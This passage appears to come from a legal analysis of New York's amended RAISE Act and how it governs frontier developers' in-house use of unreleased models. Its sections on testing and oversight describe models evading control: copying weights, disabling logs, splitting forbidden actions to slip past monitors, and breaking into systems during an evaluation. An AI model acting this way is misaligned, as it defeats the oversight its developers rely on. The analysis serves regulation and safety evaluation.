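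The common phrase "internal deployments" adds to the confusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) uses it in its account of SB 53, as do many people in the industry, but it is now a contradiction in terms under the statutory definitions in both California and New York.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine makes a more consequential slip in its April 2026 summary. It states that the amended law applies to frontier developers "who make their models available in New York", but the statute also covers models developed or operating there. A company that relied on the summary could conclude that the law did not cover Model M until release, and so overlook the separate duties on internal use.

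### Who is a third party?

Under the 2025 text, it seldom mattered whether someone with access to a model was a third party. Making the model available to a third party was deployment, and so was the developer's own use, which probably included work by anyone who was not a third party. The amended text makes deployment depend on whether the person is a third party, but does not define the term.

Suppose Model M's developer belongs to a group that also owns a bank, and the bank's staff use Model M to review loan applications. The developer could argue that the bank is not a third party in any ordinary sense, because the two companies have the same owner. It could also argue that the whole group might be one developer, because the definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". But the bank is a separate corporation that did not train the model. The amended text also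 defines "affiliate" in terms of control, and the legislature wrote "together with its affiliates" into the test that adds up a group's revenue but not into the definition of deployment.

The second argument seems somewhat stronger, because the drafters mentioned affiliates when they wanted to treat a group as one company. On that view, the bank's access is deployment, and the developer must publish a transparency report even though the public cannot use the model. On the other view, a conglomerate could give dozens of its businesses access to an unreleased model without that counting as deployment.

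Contractors are easier to classify at the extremes. A programmer on a six-month contract who works on the developer's systems, under its managers, is hard to distinguish from an employee for this purpose. A consulting firm that receives access to Model M and uses it for its own clients is plainly a third party. An accounting firm that uses Model M only to audit the developer falls between the two, because it is an independent business but does the work for the developer. The amended text gives little guidance. Its cybersecurity provision mentions "internal or external parties" who might tamper with model weights, but doesn't indicate which group includes contractors. The March 2025 print counted some contractors as employees, but only for the whistleblower protections that the legislature later removed.

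The exception may still apply when a contractor is a third party. A firm whose workers grade Model M's answers for further training receives access in order to develop Model M, so the developer has not deployed it. If the same firm uses Model M to prepare training material for Model N, the exception might not apply, because it covers developing "the frontier model" and the amended text does not add other models. A company could thus have its own employees prepare this material without deploying Model M, but might deploy it by hiring an outside firm to do so.

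If the developer rents servers from a cloud company, that company's machines hold a copy of the weights. But the definition requires the developer to make the model available "for" use, modification, copying or combination, and a host that is allowed only to store and run the model for the developer has not received it for any purpose of its own. The better view is that renting servers is not deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Kwon and Casper discuss, uses a different test, access "outside the custody of the developer", which concerns control over the model rather than, as in New York, who receives access to it.

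Outside evaluators are third parties, and the amended text calls them "third-party evaluators." Giving them access to Model M is not deployment as long as the primary purpose is to test Model M. The exception no longer covers access for testing other frontier models. If an evaluator uses Model M to generate attacks on a rival's model, its access falls outside the exception, whereas the 2025 text would have excepted it.

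Whether an early-access programme counts as deployment depends on its primary purpose. If five companies run a fixed set of tasks on Model M and return a list of failures, the programme is an evaluation. If 40 companies build products with the model for a month before release and send occasional comments, the developer has probably deployed it. The exception refers to the purpose of making the model available, which suggests that the developer's reason for granting access matters more than the recipient's reason for wanting it. Still, a developer that charges full price and never reads the feedback will struggle to show that evaluation was its primary purpose.

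Under the amended definition, a restricted release still counts as deployment, because giving a single third party access is enough. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. If a company gives such a model to selected organisations so that they can find flaws in their own software, it deploys the model, even though the public cannot use it.

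Giving a government agency access to a model may also count as deployment. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to assess models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before public release. That access is for evaluation, so it fits the exception. An agency that used Model M to write its own software would have a different purpose, and the developer would then have to decide whether a government is a third party. The more natural reading is that it is, because the definition of "deploy" refers to a third party rather than a "person", and a government agency is ordinarily a third party to a private company. The opposing argument is that the amended text defines "person" by a list that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that governments are not included.

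The removal of the exception for legal compliance could also matter here. Suppose a court in a copyright case orders the developer to give an opposing party's expert access to Model M. Under the 2025 text, the developer could have relied on that exception. Under the amended text, it would have to argue that the expert's primary purpose is to evaluate the model, which is plausible if the expert is checking whether Model M reproduces copyrighted books. If the order instead requires the developer to give the other side a working copy to use, complying may count as deploying Model M.

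## What the 2025 text required before in-house use

Section 1421 of the 2025 text required a large developer to do five things "before deploying a frontier model". The developer's own use counted as deployment, so Model M's developer would have had to finish all five before staff first used the model outside the exceptions, which was six months before any customer saw it.

Assemblymember Bores, the bill's sponsor, wanted roughly that result. In *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz assumed that the bill did not cover internal deployment. Bores replied that internal deployment was "covered in most cases", because the definition included using a model, and that testing, development and evaluation were exempt. He was discussing the March version of the bill, but both revisions kept the words "to use a frontier model". A sponsor's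 podcast remark would not settle the question in court, though this one agrees with the bill's plain wording.

### The protocol's five elements

A developer first had to "implement a written safety and security protocol". A developer that published a protocol but let its staff ignore it would probably have broken the law, because implementing a protocol means more than writing one. The definition of such a protocol in the New York State Senate's print of S6953-B had five elements.

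| Element | What the protocol had to do | What that could mean for Model M in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Protections | Describe reasonable protections and procedures that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm | Rules on who may use Model M, for which tasks and with what permissions |
| Cybersecurity | Describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access or misuse, "including by sophisticated actors" | Security for the stored weights and for staff accounts |
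| Testing | Describe in detail how the developer tests for unreasonable risk and for six specific dangers | Tests of Model M with the tools and access that staff will give it |
| Compliance | Enable the developer or a third party to comply with the Act | Instructions that staff and contractors can follow |
| Responsibility | Designate senior personnel to ensure compliance | An executive whose remit includes in-house use |

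The Act prescribed no particular protections, so the company chose its own. Bores told Labenz that a plan amounting to "we don't care about safety" would plainly be unreasonable. He also said that a developer had to plan for cyberattacks by foreign states, and that ordinary corporate security was probably too weak. The cybersecurity requirement covered all frontier models "within the large developer's control", whether or not the developer had deployed them.

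The last revision greatly weakened the compliance element. The New York State Senate's print of S6953-A, the first revision, required a protocol specific enough for a third party "to readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Under the final wording, an outsider could read the protocol and be unable to tell whether the developer had followed it. This matters more for in-house use than for a public model, which customers and independent researchers can try themselves.

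### Testing for escape and for the making of other models

The testing element required a procedure for finding out whether the model could:

- be misused;
- be modified;
- run with more computing power;
- evade the control of its developer or user;
- be combined with other software;
- be used to create another frontier model.

In each case the question was whether this could happen in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. S6953-A added the control test and the computing power test, which were not in the March print.

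To test for escape, Model M's developer might build a sealed copy of its network, give the model the tools it will have in-house, and set it a long task. Testers would then watch for attempts to copy the weights, use someone else's password or switch off the logs. Testing only the customer version would not be enough, because an in-house coding assistant may be able to change the company's own software. Staff can also run thousands of copies of it overnight, which makes the test about computing power relevant.

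The link to critical harm was open to interpretation. Suppose Model M switches off a log during the test because logging slows its work. It has evaded control without causing anything close to critical harm. A cautious developer would reason that a model able to hide a shortcut could also hide a cyberattack, but a less cautious one could call this a software fault and still comply with the wording.

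The test about creating another frontier model covered two dangers. Someone with access to Model M might use its outputs to train a cheap copy without safeguards, or Model M might pass on an unnoticed fault while helping to build Model N. Labenz described an experiment relevant to the second danger, to which he had made a small contribution. Researchers trained an OpenAI model further on 6,000 examples of insecure code, for about $25, and it became malicious on subjects that had nothing to do with code. If Model M writes careless code and the developer trains Model N on it, the damage might therefore spread well beyond careless code. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers altered a finished model rather than training a new one from scratch. But it suggests that, before training Model N, a developer could cheaply check for such faults by training a small model on a sample of Model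 M's output and examining how that model behaves.

The 2025 text required a laboratory to have the protocol in place before deploying a model. It did not settle whether using Model M only to build Model N counted as deployment.

### Keeping and publishing the protocol

The developer had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol, with the dates of any changes, for as long as a frontier model was deployed plus five years. In-house use before release or after withdrawal could lengthen this period. Suppose staff use Model M for six months before release, customers use it for two years, and staff keep using it for a year after the company withdraws it from sale. The deployment lasts three and a half years, so the developer would have had to keep the protocol for eight and a half years from the first day of staff use.

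A small change in wording might have lengthened the retention period further. The March print tied it to the time "the frontier model" was deployed, and the June print changed this to "a frontier model". On a literal reading, a company that always has some frontier model in use could never discard an old protocol.

The developer also had to conspicuously publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. It could redact what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or the privacy of employees and customers, or to withhold information protected by state or federal law. The attorney general and the division could see the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Under the March print, the attorney general could see the full text without any redactions.

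Section 1421 did not require the developer to announce that in-house use had begun. A developer whose protocol covered all its frontier models could arguably rely on it for Model M without naming the model. If the protocol did name Model M, the developer could try to redact the name as a trade secret. Information counted as a trade secret if it had economic value because competitors did not know it and the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The existence of an unreleased model could well meet that definition. The public could therefore have read about the developer's general practices and perhaps learned nothing about the model its staff were using.

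The state did not have to approve the protocol either. No version of the bill required official approval before a company introduced or significantly updated a model, although nine signatories, mostly trade associations and policy groups, warned in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* that the bill could require it. Model M's developer could have sent its protocol to the two state bodies and let its staff start using the model later the same day.

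### Test records that others could replicate

The fourth task was to record the tests the developer had used to assess the model, and their results, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The developer had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. For the escape test on Model M, the record would have needed to include the score, the task, the model's tools and permissions, the computing power it could use and the rule testers used to decide whether it had tried to escape.

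Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked why a developer with a working protocol should keep records for five years. One answer is that a flaw may be discovered long after the test. The records would then show whether the developer missed the flaw or saw it and proceeded anyway, and with an in-house model there may be no other evidence.

S6953-B weakened the duty in two ways. The first two prints had covered "any assessment" of the model, but S6953-B covered only assessments that section 1421 or the developer's own protocol required. (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the passed bill, omits this limit.) If an engineer at Model M's developer tried an alarming experiment on her own initiative, the company arguably did not have to keep the result. The change also gave companies a reason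 to keep their protocols short, because they had to document every test they promised to run.

The other weakness was that nobody outside the developer had a right to see the records. The state's right of access on request covered only the protocol. Third parties meant to replicate the tests would have needed the developer's permission or a lawsuit to see them. The bill made companies publish the testing procedure but only keep the results, although the sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, says that it made them publish "risk evaluations" as well as protocols.

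### Safeguards and the ban on deployment

The last of the five tasks was to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate subdivision barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create" such a risk. The ban covered cases where no available safeguard was good enough. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer compared the bill with proposals in California and Michigan and found that only New York's restricted deployment.

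For in-house use, appropriate safeguards would mostly concern what the model can do inside the company. The developer might deny Model M access to its own weights, have a person approve its changes to security software, and keep logs that the model cannot alter. Teaching Model M to refuse a stranger's questions about nerve gas does little to stop it from misusing an administrator's password.

The words "doing so" tied the ban to a particular deployment, so it could apply differently to use by staff and use by customers. If Model M gave dangerous help with pathogens, the developer might lawfully have let 200 vetted employees use it under supervision, even though the ban prevented its release. Conversely, a model safe enough to release as a chatbot might have been too dangerous to use in-house as an autonomous research agent with access to the company's servers.

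The ban probably also continued to apply after the first day, because using a model is an ongoing activity. Suppose further training in the third month makes Model M much better at breaking into computers, and no safeguard reduces the risk to a reasonable level. On this reading, the staff would have had to stop using it for office work and coding. The company could still have trained and tested the model under the exceptions, which would have given it a chance to repair the model. The exceptions also meant that the ban did not prevent a developer from creating, storing or experimenting on a dangerous model.

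### How much risk was unreasonable?

The 2025 text did not define "unreasonable risk" or set a probability for it. It also did not indicate whether a model's benefits counted, or whether a developer could point to equally dangerous models already on the market. Labenz told Bores that a pandemic like COVID-19 might kill 10 million people, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one amounts to 100 expected deaths, the number in the definition of critical harm. The Act did not indicate whether such a chance would be too high, and nobody can measure the risk from a model that precisely.

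Earlier in the interview, Labenz asked how a company could tell whether its risk was reasonable. Bores answered that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, and that the right precautions for AI would change within months. He had received about as many requests for more detail as for less.

If benefits did count, the wording gave a court no guidance on how to weigh them against the risks of in-house use. The company gets nearly all the benefit of the six months, while the public bears part of the risk. A public release would also give outsiders some benefit. But with in-house use, the company knows every user and can switch the model off in minutes.

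The case for the ban is mainly about competition. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores imagines a company that spends six months on safety testing and loses customers to a rival that spends three. The company then cuts its own testing to three months, then two, then one. A legal minimum would spare careful companies the choice between testing and keeping customers. Bores says New York's cybersecurity rules already do this for financial firms and businesses that hold residents' data. In the podcast, he compared AI developers to tobacco companies whose own research showed that smoking caused cancer, and argued that a company whose tests reveal such a danger should have to act.

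The argument also applies to in-house use, but less well. Using a model early wins no customers, but it can speed up research on the next model, so companies are still tempted to shorten testing. Rivals and regulators can see when a company releases a model, but they cannot easily see when its staff start using one. A legal minimum does little to reassure a careful company that cannot tell whether its rivals comply.

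Critics objected that a developer could not know in advance whether it was complying. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, asked how a laboratory could establish beforehand that a model with unpredictable abilities posed no unreasonable risk. He expected companies to protect themselves with ever longer test reports, and judges with little technical training to define the standard in the first few cases. Reason Foundation complained in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill gave no examples, metrics or probability thresholds, leaving the attorney general to decide. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law, said in Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* (2025) that developers cannot foresee everything outsiders will do with a general-purpose model.

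Ebers's point is much weaker for in-house use, where the users are the developer's own staff and the developer decides what they may do. Frazier's point still applies, because a model's abilities can surprise the people who built it.

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, replied to Frazier that every law contains vague terms and that critics could make most of these objections to any law. He argued that open standards have an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because they let companies choose the measures that hamper innovation least. Salib is right that courts apply standards of reasonableness all the time, but they usually do so after an accident, when they can examine an injury and trace its cause. The ban would have required a court to judge a probability, possibly before anything had gone wrong.

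In practice, the developer's own documents would probably have decided most cases. If Model M failed the escape test and the company began using it the next day without new safeguards, the attorney general would have had a strong case. If the tests found nothing, the state would have had to prove that better tests would have found something. Still, the ban applied if deployment "would create" the risk, so a company could not escape it by testing badly. Bores describes the ban more narrowly, as covering models that a company's "own tests find" too risky, and MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) likewise refers to the developer's own determination.

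Rinehart also raised the cost of compliance. He had several language models read the bill, and they estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These are rough guesses based on an earlier print of the bill, which imposed more duties. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, less than 0.2 per cent of what Model M cost to train. Delay would have been a bigger burden on a developer if the tests took weeks and the staff could not use the model in the meantime.

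### If Model M stayed within the exceptions

Suppose the developer instead spends the six months only training Model M further and evaluating it, and nobody uses it for letters, product code or work on Model N. The developer then has not deployed the model, so it does not have to complete any of the five tasks. The ban does not apply either, however dangerous the model is, because it prohibits only deployment. The retention periods do not start, because both depend on how long a model is deployed. If the sales department begins to use Model M in the fourth month, the developer must complete all five tasks before that first use.

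The 2025 text required a large developer to review each year any protocol "required by this section", taking account of industry best practices and of changes in what its models could do, and to republish the protocol after any material change. If Model M is the company's first frontier model and stays within the exceptions, section 1421 requires no protocol, so the annual review would not start either. Even if Model M were in ordinary staff use, its six months in-house could end before the first review, however much its abilities had changed.

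A company that had already deployed an older frontier model had to have a protocol, whose cybersecurity element also covered Model M's weights. Its annual review had to consider the capabilities of all its frontier models. A newcomer whose only model had not yet been deployed had neither duty, although it was likely to have the least experience of protecting a model. Both companies had to report safety incidents, since that duty did not depend on deployment.

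### The pre-training plan and the outside audits

The March bill would have required the newcomer, like any would-be large developer, to write a shortened protocol before training. According to the New York State Senate's print, this protocol could omit the two elements on testing, since there was no model to test, but it still had to cover protections, cybersecurity and the senior staff responsible. S6953-A kept the protocol but no longer required the newcomer to publish it, only to send a redacted copy to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. S6953-B removed the protocol requirement for newcomers. Under the 2025 text, a newcomer could therefore train Model M for 90 days and study it for months more without a written plan for protecting its weights.

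Both earlier prints also required an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed the company's internal controls, listed any breaches and signed a report. The company would have had to keep the report, publish it with redactions and send it to the state. The March print also required the company to tell the attorney general its total spending on computing to train its frontier models, which could have revealed that a large unreleased model existed.

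Bores told Labenz that the bill was largely letting companies "grade their own homework", subject to two checks, the audit and the standard of reasonableness. The audit was dropped before the legislature voted, leaving only the reasonableness standard. According to MultiState, the audit had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Frazier doubted that there were enough qualified auditors, and Labenz worried that auditors would depend on the goodwill of the companies they examined. But MultiState also notes that a California working group on frontier AI recommended independent assessment in the week of the vote.

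Open States' *A 6453* (2025) dates the Assembly's final revision to 9 June, three days before the bill passed, which helps explain why Rinehart still criticised the audit on 11 June. Reason Foundation described the audit as part of the passed bill, and the National Law Review listed it among the requirements of the signed statute.

For in-house use, the audit was probably the greater loss. The duty to hire an auditor began when the Act took effect or 90 days after a company became a large developer, whichever was later, and did not depend on deployment. A company that kept Model M in the laboratory would have had few other duties for the auditor to check. But the auditor could have examined internal documents to check whether staff used the model only for training and evaluation. Without an audit, the company decided for itself whether its use fell within the exceptions, and the 2025 text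 did not require it to tell anyone its decision.

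## What developers must now publish about internal use

From 1 January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which is its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Polk notes that California imposes the same duty. The duty does not depend on deployment, so Model M's developer needs a framework whether it sells the model, keeps it for staff or only runs tests on it.

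### When the duty begins

Under the amended text, a company with enough revenue can no longer train and study its first frontier model without a written plan. A company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of its first frontier training run, and section 1421 allows no time after that to write the framework. Read literally, the text requires a company with $2 billion in revenue to have a framework that same day.

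Revenue alone can also trigger the duty. Suppose a laboratory uses an unreleased frontier model throughout 2027 and earns more than $500 million for the first time that year. It needs a framework on 1 January 2028, even if nothing about the model or its use has changed. A laboratory that is funded by investors and earns little never needs one. The 2025 text would have required it to complete a protocol before its staff used the model for office work, so the amendments removed its duty to have a written plan.

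The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects. It covers the developer's frontier models in general and does not have to name any of them, so the public could read all of it without learning that Model M exists.

### How much use is extensive?

One of the ten subjects is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The amended text does not define "extensively". A developer could measure it by the number of staff who use the model, the computing power they use, the share of the company's work that depends on the model, or how long the use lasts.

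These measures can conflict. Suppose 3,000 office workers each use Model M to write a few letters a week, while five engineers run 2,000 copies of it day and night with permission to change training code. The office workers' use is extensive by headcount but trivial by computing power. The reverse is true of the engineers' use, which is surely more dangerous. "Extensively" ordinarily refers to amount, so a single copy of Model M with an administrator's password might not count.

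The developer can therefore decide, within limits, what counts as extensive use. If it set the threshold at more than 90 per cent of employees, the attorney general could argue that the framework no longer described the decision the statute refers to. A definition based on several measures would be much harder to challenge. No court or agency has interpreted the term.

"Decision" is also open to argument. Kwon and Casper point out that companies move gradually from experiment to reliance, so a developer that gives Model M to one team after another may never decide to use it extensively. The statute seems to be written for cases where somebody does decide. A careful framework would set the point of decision in advance, for example before any team outside research receives access.

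The Carnegie Endowment reads California's version as requiring the framework to explain why the company believes its measures are adequate. New York's wording requires less, since the developer must describe how it reviews adequacy but need not publish the result for any particular in-house model. Only California's law applied when Model M's developer made its decision in October 2026.

### Stolen weights and evaded monitors

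The framework must also cover the security of "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". A company that sells access to a model over the internet normally keeps the weights to itself. Those weights are better read as still unreleased after the launch, because "unreleased" describes the weights and not the model.

This is narrower than the cybersecurity element of the old protocol, which also covered misuse and mentioned sophisticated actors. An employee who secretly has Model M plan a cyberattack does not modify or transfer the model's weights. That risk falls under another subject, "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of frontier models, which expressly includes the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms.

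That item does not include the word "extensively", so it covers even one researcher's use of Model M if the risk is large enough. It also has no exception for research, so the hardest question under the 2025 text does not arise. A developer that has Model M write the training code for Model N is, on any ordinary reading, using Model M internally, and its framework must address the risk.

It is less certain whether testing counts as internal use. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. A developer could argue that evaluation is part of development, which the definition of catastrophic risk lists separately from use. That argument would change little about what the developer must publish, since the framework's items on capability thresholds and mitigations also apply to catastrophic risks from development.

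The amended text does not define "oversight mechanisms" either. The phrase presumably covers logs, human approval of risky actions, and a second model that reads the first one's work. Suppose that, to speed up an experiment, a model splits a forbidden action into steps too small for any monitor to flag. A detailed framework would explain how the developer looks for such behaviour and when it would restrict or switch off the model. Even if one evaded monitor threatens nobody's life, the framework has to address what might happen, and a model that can evade a monitor during an experiment might also do so during a cyberattack.

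### The framework beside the old protocol

| | Protocol (2025 text) | Framework (amended text) |
|---|---|---|
| When a company needs it | Before deployment, which included most in-house use | As long as it is a large frontier developer |
| Internal use | Covered through the definition of "deploy" | Listed as a subject |
| Testing | Six dangers chosen by the legislature | Thresholds and assessments chosen by the developer |
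| Outside assessors | Not required | Developer describes how it uses them |
| Incident response | Not among the five elements | Listed as a subject |
| Responsibility | Designated senior personnel | "Internal governance practices" |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to replicate | No equivalent duty |
| Copies for the state | Sent to two agencies, with a fuller version on request | No separate copy |
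| Limit on risk | No deployment that created an unreasonable risk | Whatever limit the developer sets |

The framework covers more subjects than the old protocols did, but the statute controls less of what the developer writes about each. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the old protocols as a condition of deployment. The framework is not such a condition. A company without one breaks the law, but section 1421 does not make its use of Model M unlawful.

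The developer also decides how much mitigation is enough and how much risk may remain afterwards. The statute does require some mitigation, because it defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

### A company's promise as the legal standard

Under the New York State Senate's text of S8828, a large frontier developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine. The law's prohibitions therefore depend on each company's framework.

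Suppose a test shows that Model M can escape from a sealed network, and the developer lets staff keep using it. Under the 2025 text, the question would have been whether that use created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, the question is whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework bars in-house use after such a result, the developer has broken the law. If it requires a committee to weigh the result, and the committee met and approved the use, the developer has complied. Two companies could therefore take the same risk with equally dangerous models, and only the one with the stricter framework would be liable.

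Under this arrangement, a company can know in advance what it must do, which answers the main complaint about "unreasonable risk". The attorney general can prove a violation by comparing the company's conduct with its framework, without estimating the probability of a disaster or waiting for one. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues that making voluntary practices legal duties stops companies from quietly abandoning them as models improve or competition intensifies.

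But the rule rewards vague or modest promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said SB 53's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. That is true of New York's rule too. Public criticism may deter a company from publishing a feeble plan, but only weakly when outsiders can't see how the company uses the model.

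### Changes, redactions and false statements

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The 30 days run from the modification, and the statute does not require the developer to publish first. Suppose Model M fails its escape test on 1 February 2027, and the published framework bars further staff use after a failure. The developer changes the rule on 2 February, lets staff keep using the model, and publishes the change on 4 March. The attorney general could argue that a developer must comply with its published framework until it publishes a new one. The wording somewhat favors the developer, since a 30-day period makes most sense if changes can take effect before publication. Either way, the developer would have to publicly justify removing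 the rule just after the model failed the test.

A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the text it removed for five years. These grounds could cover a lot of information about internal use. For example, an exact account of how monitors watch Model M might help an intruder, and a list of the tasks that staff give it might help a competitor. Section 1421 does not give the state a right to see a fuller version on request.

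The section also prohibits all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. Both prohibitions apply even if the developer has not deployed a model, so the one on catastrophic risk is the only duty in section 1421 that binds the investor-funded laboratory while it keeps its model in-house. If the laboratory tells a newspaper that the model cannot access its own weights, knowing that it can, the statement may well violate the Act.

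A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its framework and skips a required review has a defence for saying that it complied, but apparently none for skipping the review. The rule also doesn't require a company to make statements, so the laboratory could avoid the problem by telling the newspaper nothing.

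### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A model that is never given to outsiders therefore needs no report, and neither does a variant kept in-house. If the developer releases Model M with safeguards and its researchers continue to use a version without them, the report covers the released version.

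When Model M goes on sale in April 2027, its report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer below the revenue threshold can stop there, without a word about danger. Model M's developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under the framework, and their results;
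- how far third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for the model.

It may put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model.

The report does not have to disclose when staff began using Model M or what they used it for. It is less clear whether it must summarise the risk assessments from those six months. The statute refers to "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" conducted under the framework, and an assessment of internal use fits those words. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to the state. New York copied that arrangement, so a developer could argue that internal-use findings belong only in the confidential summaries.

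The argument for including them seems stronger, at least for findings that also matter to customers. If Model M evaded a monitor in December, that is evidence about the model the developer is now selling. But the public would still learn of it months later.

### What five companies commit to

The frameworks that large developers have already published for California are the best available evidence of what New Yorkers will be able to read. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve for SB 53. OpenAI (2026) announced an equivalent on 28 May, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under the California law. xAI (2025) declared that its framework complied with SB 53, and xAI (2026) is a later version, effective from 30 June. The other two are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's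 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Company | What triggers a review of internal use | Assessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not given in its announcement | Tiers of capability for several risks, including sabotage and loss of control | Not given in its announcement |
| OpenAI | "Some cases" involving evasion of oversight | Risk tiers, tests and a written justification | Company leadership, advised by a safety group |
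| Google DeepMind | High-risk internal use of a model that has reached certain capability levels | Assessment of the remaining risk, with a fuller safety case at higher levels | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | Internal deployment, treated as one type of deployment | Regular assessments using monitoring data and tests | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI | Development or "use"; integration into its own systems that materially increases risk | Full assessment at least once a year | Nobody named |

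Google DeepMind has the most useful trigger. It defines high-risk internal deployment by what employees do with the model, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. That definition would cover the five engineers with their 2,000 copies of Model M, but probably not the 3,000 letter writers, whose use is extensive in New York's sense but poses little danger.

Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment of a new model's critical capabilities before its first external deployment, but not before internal use begins. It does check for new capabilities after later rounds of training, and it can draw on evidence of how much a model is speeding up the company's own research. It requires safeguards against misuse, such as help with weapons, only for external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to control its own employees.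 The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new section on governance thin and objects that the company still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The criticism is apt for internal use, because "the appropriate governance function" could mean almost anyone at Google.

Meta is clearer about responsibility. Its Director of Alignment and Risk handles the assessments and internal-use reports, and a Chief AI Officer oversees the process. In cybersecurity, if a model solves at least 75 per cent of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back the planned deployment until harder tests are complete. This rule appears to delay internal use as well, because Meta lists internal deployment as a type of deployment. Meta also promises that its public reports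 on released models will include evidence of risks observed during internal deployment, which is more than New York clearly requires.

OpenAI's wording may create a compliance problem in New York. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released to outsiders, but to in-house models only in "some cases", which it does not specify, and then only for the risk that a model evades oversight. New York's item covers all catastrophic risk from internal use, including evasion of oversight. An employee who used an unreleased model to design a pathogen would create a risk within the statute but arguably outside OpenAI's stated scope. Other passages partly address this. They provide for approving continued development and internal use where the remaining risk is acceptable, and they describe quite fully how OpenAI protects unreleased weights, with encryption, logging and approval by more than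 one person.

xAI commits to proceed with the development or use of a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. "Use" might include its own, but xAI has no section on the subject, and it calls exact scenarios of losing control speculative. A framework this general seems the most exposed to New York's demand for a description "in detail".

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy alongside the legal document. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, updated in February 2026 according to its *Voluntary Commitments*, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both companies explain that the voluntary policy can go further than the law. Keeping the two separate also limits what a regulator can enforce as a breach of the legal framework, whether or not the companies intended this.

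### The dispute over OpenAI's safeguards

The first public test of the California duty concerned safeguards that OpenAI had promised for internal use. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had violated SB 53 by skipping the protections against deception and sabotage that this rating required.

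OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and expert judgment. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

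The episode shows a weakness in making companies comply with their own rules. OpenAI wrote the condition, designed the tests for it and interpreted the results. A court could reject OpenAI's interpretation, but it would still be working from the wording OpenAI chose.

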